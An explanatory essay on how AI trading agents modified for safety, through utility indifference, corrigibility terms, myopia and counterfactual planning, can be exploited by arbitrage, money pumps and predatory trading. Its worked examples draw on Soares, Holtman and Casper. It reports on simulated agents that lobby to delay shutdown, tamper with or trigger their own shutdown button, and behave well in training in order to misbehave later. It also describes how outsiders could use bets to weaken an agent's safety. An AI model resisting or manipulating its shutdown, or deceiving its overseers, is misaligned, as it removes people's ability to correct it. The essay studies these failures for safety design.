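# Arbitrage against AI agents modified for safety

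## What a safety modification changes and how others can profit from it

An AI agent that trades, bids or negotiates acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose money it handles and who bears its losses. Designers usually change such agents to make them earn more, but AI safety researchers have also proposed changes that would make agents less dangerous but reduce their performance somewhat. A safety modification is a deliberate change of this kind to an agent's objective, beliefs, planning horizon or permitted actions. The modified agent departs from ordinary profit-seeking in a regular pattern, which other people in the market may learn. An exploiter is anyone who profits by knowing or inferring how the agent decides. The baseline for measuring the damage is the unmodified benchmark, which is the same agent without the safety modification.

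The first of the five kinds of modification that matter here addresses the worry that an AI will resist being switched off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, pointed out that rational agents have default incentives to resist being shut down or altered, and they called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections anyway. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An ordinary AI has a reason to seize the detonator. Utility indifference aims to remove that reason by adding a compensating term to the agent's utility, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown. Such an agent may plan as if nobody will ever switch it off.

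Myopia, the second kind, makes an agent ignore consequences beyond a set horizon, or consequences that pass through other agents' decisions. This removes the motive for long-term schemes and for manipulating people. Fixed limits and prohibitions guard against catastrophic actions by ruling out certain actions whatever the agent calculates. An agent that assumes the worst picks the option whose worst plausible outcome is least bad, so that a mistaken picture of the world does not lead it into a ruinous gamble. Finally, a designer can leave some pairs of options unranked, so that the agent neither prefers one to the other nor treats them as equal. Designers hope that an agent with no ranking between shutting down and carrying on will not pay or plot to move from one to the other.

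### Fair prices, Dutch books and money pumps

Suppose an agent thinks an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening. The fair price of a bet that pays $100 if it happens is then $30, because at that price the agent expects neither gain nor loss. More generally, a bet that pays S has a fair price of qS, where q is the agent's degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls q the betting quotient. A reservation price extends this idea to anything an agent might trade. It is the highest price at which the agent will buy, or the lowest at which it will sell. A risk-neutral agent has the same reservation price for buying and selling a bet. A cautious agent might buy the $100 bet for at most $25 and sell it for at least $35. The prices in between are its no-trade range.

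A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. A supplement of the same title to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology gives a simple example. An agent believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. It will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the agent spends $1.02 to get $1 and loses two cents either way.

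In a money pump the loss comes from a sequence of trades, each acceptable when it arrives, which leaves the agent with less than it started with and nothing in return. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells of a new professor who prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The professor holds A. A dean swaps it for C in return for $20, swaps C for B for another $20, and then swaps B back to A for a third $20. The professor holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. (The two terms overlap in practice, and some economists use them as synonyms.)

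Neither example shows that anyone will actually lose money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an agent with inconsistent beliefs can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of the same bets would give the agent a sure gain. Inconsistency is more likely to cause real losses when the agent must post prices and its opponents choose which side to take. A market maker, a trader who continuously quotes prices for buying and selling, is in nearly that position. The professor could also have looked ahead. Gustafsson shows that someone who foresees all three offers takes the first trade and refuses the second, though he also constructs other sequences of offers that exploit even agents with foresight.

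### Six ways to take the money

In both Dutch books and money pumps, an exploiter can make a sure profit by trading with the agent alone, because the agent's prices are inconsistent with one another.

Two-sided arbitrage can exploit an agent whose prices are perfectly consistent with each other but differ from everyone else's. If a modified agent will pay $60 for a contract that ordinary participants sell at $50, the exploiter buys from them, sells to the agent and keeps $10. In the textbook version, this takes no capital and carries no risk. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why real arbitrage can require capital and carry risk, using the example of two identical German bond futures, one priced at DM240,000 in London and the other at DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the first and sells the second must deposit DM6,500 with the exchanges. If the Frankfurt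 price rises to DM250,000 before the gap closes, the exchange demands another DM5,000, and a trader without the cash has to close the position at a loss. Anyone who arbitrages against an AI agent and cannot complete both trades at once faces the same risk, because the agent's mispricing may get worse before the exploiter can close the position.

Forced orders give others a third way to profit. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, modelled what happens when large traders know that one of them has to sell. The others sell first and buy back afterwards. In a simplified version of their market, the price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for every 100 shares sold. An agent that must sell 1,000 shares, if undisturbed, pushes the price down to $90 and receives $95,000. If an exploiter first sells 500 shares for $48,750, the agent sells from $95 down to $85 and receives $90,000.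 The exploiter then buys its 500 shares back for $43,750, making a profit of $5,000, equal to the agent's loss.

An exploiter that knows the trigger, the event that activates a safety rule, can cause the forced sale instead of waiting for it. Suppose the agent holds its 1,000 shares under a standing rule to sell everything once the price touches $95. The exploiter's own 500-share sale pushes the price to $95 and triggers the rule. If the price later recovers to $100, the agent has sold $100,000 worth of shares for $90,000. Half of the difference goes to the exploiter and half to ordinary buyers. Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that this kind of predation is most intense when there are few predators, and that it is profitable when the market is illiquid and the victim's position is large relative to what other traders can absorb. A small agent in a deep market is therefore much less at risk.

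Threats do not require a market. The exploiter demands payment for withholding some harm, and succeeds if the agent's way of deciding gives the threat more weight than it deserves. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) includes a related but unusual case, XOR blackmail, in its survey of such problems. An infallible predictor tells the agent that exactly one of two things is true: either the agent will send the predictor $100, or it has a lesion that will harm it later. Paying would not cure a lesion, but an agent that follows evidential decision theory pays anyway, because it chooses whichever act would be the best news about its situation.

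Sixth, an agent that regularly trades at slightly wrong prices can lose its share of the market's wealth to participants with more accurate prices, even if none of them knows the agent exists.

### What ordinary participants do to the agent's odds

Two-sided arbitrage needs ordinary participants to take the other half of the trade, but their presence can also make exploitation impossible. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines that you believe eating an apple will save your life. You would pay $10 million for one, but the mistake costs you nothing because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. If you instead believe that only apples from one farm will save you, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge you far more.

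Laibson illustrates this with a consumer who has 3, 2 and 1 units of consumption for three days. Each day, the consumer gives that day's consumption twice the weight of any later day's, and wrongly expects to weigh days two and three equally when day two comes. A lone trader offers to exchange the original plan for 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46, which the consumer rates just as highly. The consumer accepts, and on day two the trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the two remaining portions. The consumer accepts again and ends with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less than the original plan on every day. The trader keeps about a third of a unit out of six. Competing traders make better offers. The first exchange then gives 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the second gives 3, 2 and 1, so the consumer returns to the original plan and loses nothing.

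Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that in competitive equilibrium no consumer goes through a series of trades that strictly shrinks what they began with (a Dutch book), whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The proof assumes time-separable preferences, meaning roughly that the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its dates. An agent that leaves options unranked has no such sum, so the theorem does not obviously cover it. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that Dutch books become plausible when trading is costly, but only against agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. An agent that plans as if it will never be switched off has such a belief by design.

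Competition also fails when the agent overlooks part of the price. Laibson's example is a $29.99 printer that uses $2,400 of ink over four years. In his model of retail banking, no bank makes excess profits, because the hidden fees that naive customers pay subsidize cheaper accounts for informed customers. A rival that advertises honest prices attracts no customers, because informed customers prefer the subsidy. A myopic agent looks much like the naive customer, because it counts any charge beyond its horizon as zero.

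### When a loss counts as exploitation

*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) defines an agent as open to exploitation when a profit-seeking trader can offer it a harmful transaction that it will accept. Judging harm requires a baseline. *Consumer Vulnerability and Behavioral Biases* (Fang and Wu, 2020) compares a market of biased human consumers with a market of unbiased ones and measures the percentage fall in certainty equivalent, the sure sum a person would value as highly as their risky prospects. For AI agents, the baseline is the unmodified benchmark. A modified agent is exploited if its principal does worse than with the benchmark, someone else profits from the difference, and that person could do it again.

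Repetition matters because every trader sometimes loses money. An agent that sells a share the evening before its price doubles has made a loss, but others can't rely on it to repeat the mistake. (*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, sets a more demanding standard, under which a trader exploits a set of beliefs only by earning unbounded profit from them at limited risk.) Mutually beneficial trades fall outside the definition too. A cautious agent that buys insurance at a fair premium pays for something its principal may well want, so the insurer's profit is not evidence of a flaw.

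An agent can lose without anyone else profiting. Laibson gives his consumer a different starting plan of 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, and after trading in competitive markets the consumer ends with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six and no trader has taken any, yet on each of the three days the consumer judges the result worse than the original plan. A safety modification can do similar damage, for instance by keeping an agent out of a profitable market. This loss to the principal isn't exploitation, but it belongs in any decision about whether to adopt the modification.

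This test differs from the philosophers' in one respect. Gustafsson requires that the exploiter know nothing the agent does not, since losing to a better-informed opponent need not be a sign of irrationality. But the principal has still lost money, even if the agent was rational. The benchmark instead accounts for superior information by comparing losses. If the unmodified agent would have lost the same amount to the same insider, the modification did not cause the loss.

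To profit repeatedly, an exploiter must identify the agent among the other participants, infer the rule it follows, reach it with an offer or a price movement, and repeat the trade before anyone corrects the rule. Laibson cites work by Ru and Schoar on credit-card issuers that identified and reached less educated customers on a large scale, sending them offers by post with low introductory rates and heavy late fees. On inference, Brunnermeier and Pedersen recall that when the bank UBS Warburg proposed to hire the traders of the collapsed energy company Enron without taking over their positions, critics objected that the traders would know what those positions were. Because the exploiter needs all four steps, blocking any one of them protects the agent from repeated exploitation.

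### Casper's Achilles heels

In early work on this question, Casper proposed the Achilles Heel hypothesis, which holds that an AI can be very good at pursuing its goals and still have decision-theoretic weaknesses that appear only in adversarial situations. Even a highly capable AI may therefore fail to notice or repair a weakness that a human could spot. A weakness counts as an Achilles heel if design or training can introduce it, it persists over time, it causes failures in niche situations, and it does little or no harm in typical ones. Because of the last condition, a long record of good results in ordinary conditions is almost no evidence that a trading agent is free of such weaknesses.

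The paper surveys nine candidates. One of the simplest, which Casper takes from Oesterheld and Conitzer, is a game against a predictor that has a model of the agent. Before each round, the predictor assigns a $1 loss to the box it expects the agent to choose and a $3 gain to the other. An agent that follows causal decision theory treats the contents as already settled. At least one box has a 50% or better chance of holding the $3, so the agent expects to gain at least $1 on average. It therefore keeps playing, and loses $1 each round, for as long as the game is offered. A market participant who can run a copy of the same commercial model can predict the agent fairly well, though not infallibly.

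Casper relies on thought experiments and arguments about what different training methods would teach. He ran no agents, and he concedes that real systems may not follow any single decision theory consistently. He also gives a reason to doubt that the weaknesses would last, because an agent can often recognise the flaw in its own method when choosing what to build, and so create a successor without it. If a trading agent writes its own sub-programs, the successor might lack a safety property as well as the weakness, although Casper adds that the argument need not apply to every corrigibility measure.

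Two of his nine candidates are close to the safety modifications. One is treating the future as infinite. Such an agent can keep paying forever to maintain a reserve that doubles in value at each step, and never draw on it. The other, first on his list, is corrigibility itself, which he includes because a correction usually ranks poorly by the agent's current goals. The only weakness he records for it is that people can intervene. He lists bad bets against most of the other candidates but not this one, and he does not examine whether an agent built to accept shutdown would also misprice what it buys and sells.

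## Agents that plan as if they will not be switched off

The question Casper left open has a definite answer for utility indifference, because the definition of the modification determines what the agent will pay for any contract. An agent with the simplest version of the modification values most goods and bets correctly but misvalues anything connected with its own shutdown, including some ordinary contracts.

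### The correcting term

In Armstrong's original construction, a chance event X has two outcomes, X = 0 and X = 1, and X = 1 sets off the explosives. He leaves the agent's utility unchanged in every world where X = 0. In each world where X = 1, he subtracts the average utility of all the X = 1 worlds that share its history up to X, and adds the average utility of the X = 0 worlds that share that history. Both outcomes then have the same average utility, and Armstrong proved that, until X occurs, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X = 1. This helps safety but is bad for the principal, because the agent will accept the same odds on X whether that probability is 1% or 99%.

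Soares and colleagues applied the idea to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes a first action, a. Its operators then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a second action. One utility function, N, measures success at the agent's normal work, and another, S, rewards shutting down. The agent maximises a combined utility U:

U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a), if somebody does

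The correcting term is

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Here E[N | no press, a] is the average value of N after action a when nobody presses the button. This first part compensates the agent for the normal work it loses by shutting down, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part cancels whatever the agent would gain from S, which removes its reason to cause a press. f(a) depends only on the first action, so it can't affect the choice of the second, and an agent that sees the button pressed still shuts down.

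Now let p be the probability of a press after action a. The agent's expected utility weighs the two cases:

E[U | a] = (1 − p) × E[N | no press, a] + p × (E[S | press, a] + f(a))

Substituting the definition of f(a) cancels S in the second bracket and leaves E[N | no press, a]. Both cases are now worth the same, so p drops out:

E[U | a] = E[N | no press, a]

The agent will therefore not give up any normal utility to change the chance that someone presses the button, which is what the designers wanted. But it also chooses the same first action as an ordinary maximiser of N that was certain nobody would press the button.

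### Crash insurance at a quarter of the fair price

Suppose N is the principal's money. The agent's price for a contract that pays $100 if some event happens is then $100 times the probability of that event given no press.

Suppose a market crash has a 10% probability. The operators press the shutdown button 80% of the time after a crash, perhaps because they fear what the agent will do next, and 10% of the time otherwise. The probability of a crash without a press is 10% × 20% = 2%, and the probability of a calm market without a press is 90% × 90% = 81%. Crashes therefore make up 2 in 83, or 2.4%, of the cases in which nobody presses. Because the agent plans as if nobody will press, it will sell $100 of crash cover for anything above $2.41, although the fair price is $10.

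An exploiter can buy this cover at $2.50 and sell identical cover to ordinary participants at $10. If the market crashes, the exploiter collects $100 from the agent's principal and passes it on to the buyer. If not, nobody claims. The exploiter keeps $7.50 either way, as long as the principal can pay. This is two-sided arbitrage, and the principal bears the cost:

| Outcome | True probability | Weight in the agent's plan | Principal's gain or loss |
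|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, button pressed | 8% | 0% | −$97.50 |
| Crash, no press | 2% | 2.4% | −$97.50 |
| No crash, button pressed | 9% | 0% | +$2.50 |
| No crash, no press | 81% | 97.6% | +$2.50 |

The principal loses an average of $7.50 per contract under the true probabilities, but the agent's weights give the same contract an expected profit of 9 cents. The agent doesn't count the sale as a loss because most crashes lead to a press, and after a press the correcting term gives it the same utility as it expected without one. That compensation exists only in the agent's utility function, and the principal still has to pay the claim in dollars. The unmodified benchmark would have asked for $10, so the whole loss comes from the safety modification.

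The agent makes its error when it turns forecasts into decisions, so better forecasting doesn't help. It may correctly estimate the probability of the crash at 10%, and report that estimate if asked.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the event and the button press are connected. The agent's price equals the fair price multiplied by the chance that the operators don't press the button after the event, divided by the overall chance that they don't press it. Here the ratio is 20% to 83%, or about a quarter. If the operators were equally likely to press the button with or without a crash, the agent would charge the correct $10. If they pressed it 99% of the time after a crash, the agent would charge only 12 cents. So operators who respond more reliably to a crisis make the agent easier to exploit.

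The agent also overpays for the opposite bet, giving up to $97.59 for a contract that is worth $90 and pays $100 if there is no crash. Its prices for the two bets add up to $100, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it by trading only in crash contracts with it. An exploiter also needs ordinary participants to take the other side of the trades.

Those participants can also partly protect the agent. If it sells in an open market, buyers compete and it receives close to $10 per contract, so the principal loses little on average. But competition does not limit how many contracts the agent sells. It still sees a profit of about $7.59 in each one and will sell as many as its limits allow. If it sells $10 million of cover for $1 million, the principal has a 10% chance of owing $10 million.

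More ordinary contracts have the same problem. Suppose the agent rents computers for three years, and the lease lets the principal cancel if the operators shut the agent down. That clause has value only if the button is pressed, so the agent would give it up for a one-cent discount. If the rent is $1,000 a month and the operators press the button after a year, the principal owes $24,000 for computers it may not need. Soares and colleagues similarly proved that the agent will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure that machinery it builds obeys a shutdown command.

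### The lottery ticket and the mechanical arm

So far the agent could not influence the button. If it can, its mistakes become much larger. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent receives 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 units. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Because the agent plans as if the button will not be pressed, it considers only the cases where the coin lands heads, and so values this plan at 10 units. It acts as though committing to press the button after tails could make the coin land heads.

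The same device works with a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 1 in 10 million chance of winning $1 million is worth 10 cents. An agent that can arrange to be shut down unless it wins will value the ticket at the full $1 million. A seller who supplied both the ticket and the arm could charge whatever the agent was able to spend, up to $1 million. The principal would almost certainly be left with a losing ticket and an agent that had switched itself off.

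Soares and colleagues point out that an agent kept away from the button might still get the operators to press it, by committing itself to destructive acts after any disappointing result. They compare this with evidential decision theory, which makes an agent pay in XOR blackmail, and suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might remove the fault. The agent would then ask what would happen if the operators were somehow kept from pressing the button, instead of looking only at cases in which they chose not to. It would still give a crash a probability of 10%, because stopping the operators does not affect the market.

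### Armstrong's random event and Fallenstein's bet

Armstrong's version avoids the lottery problem in another way. The button's signal might, for example, travel along a wire that has a tiny chance of failing, so that the agent shuts down only if the operators press the button and the signal gets through. The correcting term then equalises two cases that both follow a press, one where the signal gets through and one where it fails. The agent gives the press its true probability, and its only error is to plan, after a press, as if the signal will fail.

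This removes the reason to build the arm. If the agent presses the button after a losing ticket, it considers cases in which the wire has failed and the ticket has still lost. The insurance price is also correct again, because crashes with a press now count for their full 8%, and the 2% without a press brings the total to 10%.

The repair depends on the wire failing at random. If the agent can tamper with the wire, it can use the lottery device in a new form, by ensuring that the button is pressed and then arranging for the signal to fail only if it wins the lottery. Armstrong recommended something like a quantum measurement for the random event, partly because its probability stays constant. He also wanted to prevent the agent from ever becoming certain that the signal would get through, because the correcting term would then require the average utility of impossible worlds, which means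 dividing zero by zero.

Even if the wire is truly random, the agent plans as if the signal will fail. Fallenstein, one of Soares's co-authors, showed how this could lead it to make a ruinous bet. Suppose the signal has a 1 in 10^100 chance of failing. The agent finds a businessperson with ten times its assets and offers to press its own button. If the signal gets through, the agent pays the businessperson everything it has, and if the signal fails, the businessperson pays the agent everything they have. The businessperson agrees because the gain is almost certain. The agent expects to end up with eleven times its current assets, but it will almost certainly lose them all.

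In this story the agent proposes the bet itself, because it can see how much its probabilities differ from other people's. An exploiter could also offer a version that is void unless the operators press the button, and then wait. Hiding the wire would not prevent such bets, since anyone can see whether the agent stops after a press. The same agent is hard to exploit again because it now has no money and is switched off, but other copies of the model would accept the same terms.

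A compliance department could probably recognise Fallenstein's bet because it is an unusual contract. The repaired agent's errors in valuing long contracts are harder to spot. It still plans for a future in which pressing the shutdown button does not stop it, so it undervalues a clause that applies only if it shuts down and overvalues equipment that only a running agent can use.

### Holtman's car factory

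*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) tests several correcting terms in a simulated car factory. Society can press a button to end petrol car production. In each time step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars while lobbying to hasten or delay the button press. A petrol car is worth 2 units before the press and −2 after it, and an electric car is always worth 1. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step six. The agent has perfect foresight.

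The unmodified agent gave up some production to lobby for a delay in the button press at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried. When each round of lobbying postponed the press by at least one and a half steps, the press never came during the factory's 25-step life. With Holtman's correcting term, the agent did not lobby. It built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and switched to electric cars, however effective lobbying would have been.

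Holtman's term differs from the 2015 one in its starting point. It calculates what the agent would have earned from the actual situation at the moment of the button press if it had kept its old goals. A crash that has already happened is part of that situation, so an agent with this term should value crash insurance correctly, at $10. One of Holtman's simulations supports this. In it, the agent could make its usual ten cars or take a gamble that produced either twenty or none, and an arm pressed the button if the agent lost. With the 2015 term, the agent gambled at every chance of winning he tried, from 30% to 70%. With Holtman's term, it gambled only when the chance was at least 50%, which is the break-even point. The unmodified agent gambled only at 70%, because losing would also have ended petrol production early.

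The agent still made errors over equipment. In another simulation, it could stop production for one step to install an improvement that doubled petrol output. If the opportunity came at step three, the agent used the improvement three times before the press and made a profit. If it came at step six, the agent still stopped production, giving up ten petrol cars worth 20 units, and never used the improvement. It had predicted exactly when the press would come but did not use the prediction when deciding whether to invest.

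The agent also missed good investments. It refused when Holtman offered an improvement that raised electric output from ten cars per step to twenty. Until the button press, twenty electric cars earn the same as ten petrol cars, so the improvement looked useless to an agent planning to make petrol cars forever. The improvement cost 20 units, but that run had eight steps left after the press, and the ten extra electric cars in each would have been worth about 37 units in total at the simulation's discount rate.

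The simulation has no equipment sellers, but we can estimate from its numbers what one could charge. At step six the petrol improvement appears to add 20 units in each of eight future steps, or about 100 units after discounting. A seller who knew the press was coming could charge nearly that much for equipment that would be worthless one step later. The seller needs to know the operators' plans, so this is not quite two-sided arbitrage. But those plans may be public, as they would be if the press represented a new law.

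Holtman acknowledges that a corrigible agent invests "without anticipating the changed conditions that will apply after expected correction steps", and that the design deliberately suppresses the more efficient behaviour. He also tested partial repairs. In one scenario, the electric line would be disabled at step ten unless the agent gave up one petrol car at step three. The agent kept the car, and the factory later stood idle. When Holtman added a large penalty for any situation in which the agent could not earn a minimum reward after a press, the agent gave up the car. The penalty guarantees only that minimum, so the agent still ignores any further benefit after the press.

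A different repair applied only 90% of the correction, so the agent's plans took the press slightly into account. When the agent built a second petrol line under a separate controller, it now chose a controller that would obey a stop signal. But it also lobbied twice to delay the press, so this repair recovered some economic foresight but lost some safety.

Holtman suggests interpreting his correcting term as a virtual universe in which the agent gets to use the equipment it has just bought. Counterfactual planning turns this into a general method. The designer makes a deliberately inaccurate copy of the agent's learned world model, called the planning world. The agent finds the best action there and performs it in the real world. To install a stop button, the designer leaves the button's effect out of the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to interfere with it. Designers could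 also hide certain human defences from the agent, or add a protective barrier that doesn't exist. Knowing about any of these alterations could help an exploiter predict the agent's behaviour. For example, anyone who learns that the planning world contains an imaginary barrier knows that the agent will pay too little to protect whatever is behind it.

### Northland and Southland

A cleverer correcting term cannot remove all these errors. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no method can satisfy two attractive conditions in every situation without giving the agent circular preferences. Under the "sane pure bets" condition, if two actions leave the chance of shutdown the same, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. Under the "weak indifference" condition, if one action is better than another both when shutdown happens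 and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer it, even if the actions change the chance of shutdown. An agent that violates this condition may be willing to pay to make shutdown more or less likely.

The proof replaces shutdown with a war between Northland and Southland. The agent should be indifferent to who wins, but it can profit by sending a courier to either country with a bet on the result. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender. He charges 0.1 units to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

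| Courier's destination and bet | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| North, on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| South, on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| South, on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent plans to send a bet on Northland to the north. Switching the bet to Southland leaves the chances of victory unchanged and raises the expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.8, so the first condition requires the switch. Sending that bet south instead saves the 0.1 fee whoever wins, so the second condition requires sending it south. But the courier will now probably make Southland lose, so the first condition requires switching the bet back to Northland. Sending this bet north saves 0.1 whoever wins, so the second condition returns the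 agent to its original plan.

An agent that met both conditions could be money-pumped like Gustafsson's professor. If it could keep changing its instructions before the courier left, an exploiter could charge almost 0.7 units for each change of bet and almost 0.1 for each change of destination. That is nearly 1.6 units per round, more than any of the four plans can pay.

An agent that maximises a single utility function has no circular preferences, so it must violate one of the conditions. The agent designed by Soares and colleagues violates the first. *An Impossibility Proof* gives the example of an agent that wants paperclips and can bet on whether anyone will press its button. It will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely a press is.

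Holtman's agent uses more realistic odds of being switched off, but it is not always indifferent to the button. When pressing or disabling the button raised car production by 1% in that step, the agent did so. A bet on the button would probably have the same effect, because the winnings would give the agent a reason to bring about the result it had bet on. Holtman proposes making the button expensive to interfere with, but a large enough bet could outweigh that cost. An outsider could then offer such a bet to weaken the agent's safety, even at a financial loss.

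The proof shows that the two conditions conflict in some possible situation, but not how often a trading agent would meet one. They conflict only if some action's payoff depends on whether a shutdown occurs. Banning bets tied to shutdown would therefore help, but crash insurance is in effect such a bet, and its terms don't mention the shutdown button. An agent that leaves some options unranked could break the circle by having no preference at one of the four steps, but it would still violate one of the conditions at that step.

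One reader of *An Impossibility Proof* objected that a safe agent shouldn't satisfy the first condition. Suppose an AI is tasked with raising human intelligence. It could run careful studies, or release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also makes people love the AI too much to switch it off. Neither plan carries much risk of shutdown, so an agent that satisfies the first condition would prefer the virus. The objection is sound as a point about safety, but it doesn't help the principal of a trading agent, because an agent can refuse to alter people's values and still quote accurate odds on a crash.

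The same reader proposed giving fixed weights to the shutdown and no-shutdown cases, and evaluating each as if someone outside had set the button. The agent would then price crash insurance correctly if the insurance pays the same in both cases, because setting the button does not change the chance of a crash. It would misprice bets on the button unless the designer's fixed weight matched the true probability of a press. If the weight for shutdown were 50% and the true probability 17%, the agent would pay up to $50 for a contract that pays $100 on a press and is worth $17. That error is limited, whereas the agent in the paperclip example will accept any odds.

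### Forecasts that nobody reads

The same kind of conditioning appears in a counterfactual oracle, an AI system that answers questions about the future and is scored only when nobody reads its answer. An ordinary oracle that is scored for accuracy has a reason to give self-fulfilling answers. For instance, if traders trust it, it could name a share price and let them push the share to that level. A counterfactual oracle can't gain this way because its answer influences nobody in the cases that are scored, so it predicts what would happen if the answer went unread. One version withholds some answers in reality, while a version based on counterfactual planning withholds them only in the planning world.

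An oracle that only answers questions makes no trades, so an exploiter can't trade against it directly but can trade against the people who use its answers. Suppose a principal asks how likely a supplier is to fail this year, and the oracle answers 10%. In response, the principal lends the supplier money, which reduces the chance to 2%. If the principal still relies on the 10% figure when buying insurance, it will pay up to $10 for $100 of cover that is now worth $2. An insurer who knows about the loan can keep the difference. The principal can avoid this mistake by treating the answer as a forecast of what would have happened without the loan.

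The oracle's crash forecast also depends on how the operators choose which answers to withhold. If they choose at random, the unread cases resemble all the others, and the forecast avoids the kind of bias that distorted the insurance price. If they withhold answers only in quiet weeks, because they want to see every forecast during a crisis, the forecast will give the chance of a crash in a quiet week, and anyone who prices crash cover from it will charge too little.

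## Agents that ignore the distant future or their influence on others

Designers can make an agent myopic about time or about other agents. Myopia about time takes three forms. An agent with a cut-off horizon gives no weight to anything after a set date. An agent with steep constant discounting reduces the value of a payment by the same large proportion for every year of delay. A present-biased agent gives extra weight to whatever is available now, so its ranking of payments on two future dates can change when the earlier date arrives. Laibson's consumer, who gave the current day double weight, was present-biased.

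An agent with any of these may undervalue the future and so be open to two-sided arbitrage. A money pump needs something more, namely that the agent's relative weights change over time. Suppose an agent holds a claim to $100 at date 1. At date 0 an exploiter offers to exchange it for $120 at date 2, and at date 1 offers to reverse the exchange. Ignoring interest, the agent values the two claims as follows:

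| Type of myopia | Values at date 0 ($100 claim, $120 claim) | Values at date 1 ($100 claim, $120 claim) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off after date 1 | $100, $0 | $100, $0 |
| Constant discounting, half per date | $50, $30 | $100, $60 |
| Present bias, anything later counts half | $50, $60 | $100, $60 |

The present-biased agent will pay up to $10 at date 0 for the larger claim. At date 1 it can have $100 immediately, so it will pay up to $40 to swap back. If the exploiter charges $9 and then $39, the agent ends with the claim it started with and $48 less. The other two agents rank the claims the same way at both dates and never trade.

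A cut-off is only this consistent if it stays at a fixed calendar date, such as the end of the agent's mandate. If the horizon is always three years ahead, the agent places no value on a payment due in four years, but will value it a year from now, when it comes within the horizon. At 5% interest, an exploiter could buy a $100 claim of this kind from the agent for one cent and sell it back a year later for $86. A rolling horizon therefore leaves the agent as open to money pumps as present bias does.

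Foresight protects both kinds of agent from arbitrage, because neither will make the first trade if it predicts the second. Laibson and Yariv's theorem covers preferences of this type, so a competitive market also protects these agents.

An agent that discounts at a constant rate is safe from money pumps, but it can still sell too low. If it halves the value of money for each year of delay, it will sell $100 due next year for little more than $50, when ordinary participants would pay $95.24 for it. Over time, wealth tends to move from such agents to patient investors. Impatience also makes an agent's reservation price easier to discover. A patient buyer can refuse a price it would accept, in the hope of a lower one later. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) shows that a seller who sets prices from past purchases can reliably learn the most profitable price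 only if the buyer discounts the future steeply enough.

### A bond worth $27.23 or $200

Consider a bond that pays $10 every year for ever. At 5% interest its market value is $10 ÷ 0.05 = $200. An agent with a three-year horizon counts only the first three payments:

10/1.05 + 10/1.05² + 10/1.05³ = $27.23

An exploiter who dealt with the agent privately could buy the bond for $28 and sell it for $200.

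The market price protects the agent if it can resell the bond within three years. A sale for $200 at the end of year three is worth $172.77 today, and the three payments before then bring the bond's present value to $200. The agent doesn't care about later payments, but it can sell the bond to people who do. This works for listed shares and bonds, but an agent with a forty-year lease that nobody is ready to buy may give it up for far less than it is worth.

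The agent has no such protection against debts due in year four. It can sell a distant gain for money now, but it has no reason to bring a distant loss forward. It would promise to pay $1,000 in year four in return for $1 today, although the promise is worth $822.70 to a creditor.

Competition between lenders doesn't reliably help the agent. Suppose it wants to borrow $1,000. One lender asks for $1,216 in year four, the fair amount, and another asks for $5,000. The agent regards the two loans as equally good. Lenders could still compete on terms that the agent counts, such as offering more cash today, but they have no reason to compete on the repayment. The same thing happens with Laibson's cheap printer and its expensive ink.

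*Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on the theory of such agents, uses a very similar trade as a test of safety. An agent can press a button that gives it 1 unit of reward now but takes away 10 in the next episode. The post favours agents that reliably press the button, because an agent that gives up reward now for more later might also behave well during training so that it can misbehave once people rely on it. But a lender who offers the agent $1 today in return for $10 later is offering the same kind of trade. If the agent refuses because of the later repayment, it has the foresight that the designers were trying to remove.

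The post also describes how a myopic agent might leave the button alone. Agents at successive steps reason alike, so one that refrains can infer that its predecessor refrained too. It gives up 1 unit by refraining but avoids the 10-unit loss that its predecessor would have caused by pressing the button. An agent that reasoned this way might turn down the bad loan, but it would again have a motive to deceive.

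### Gym members and borrowers

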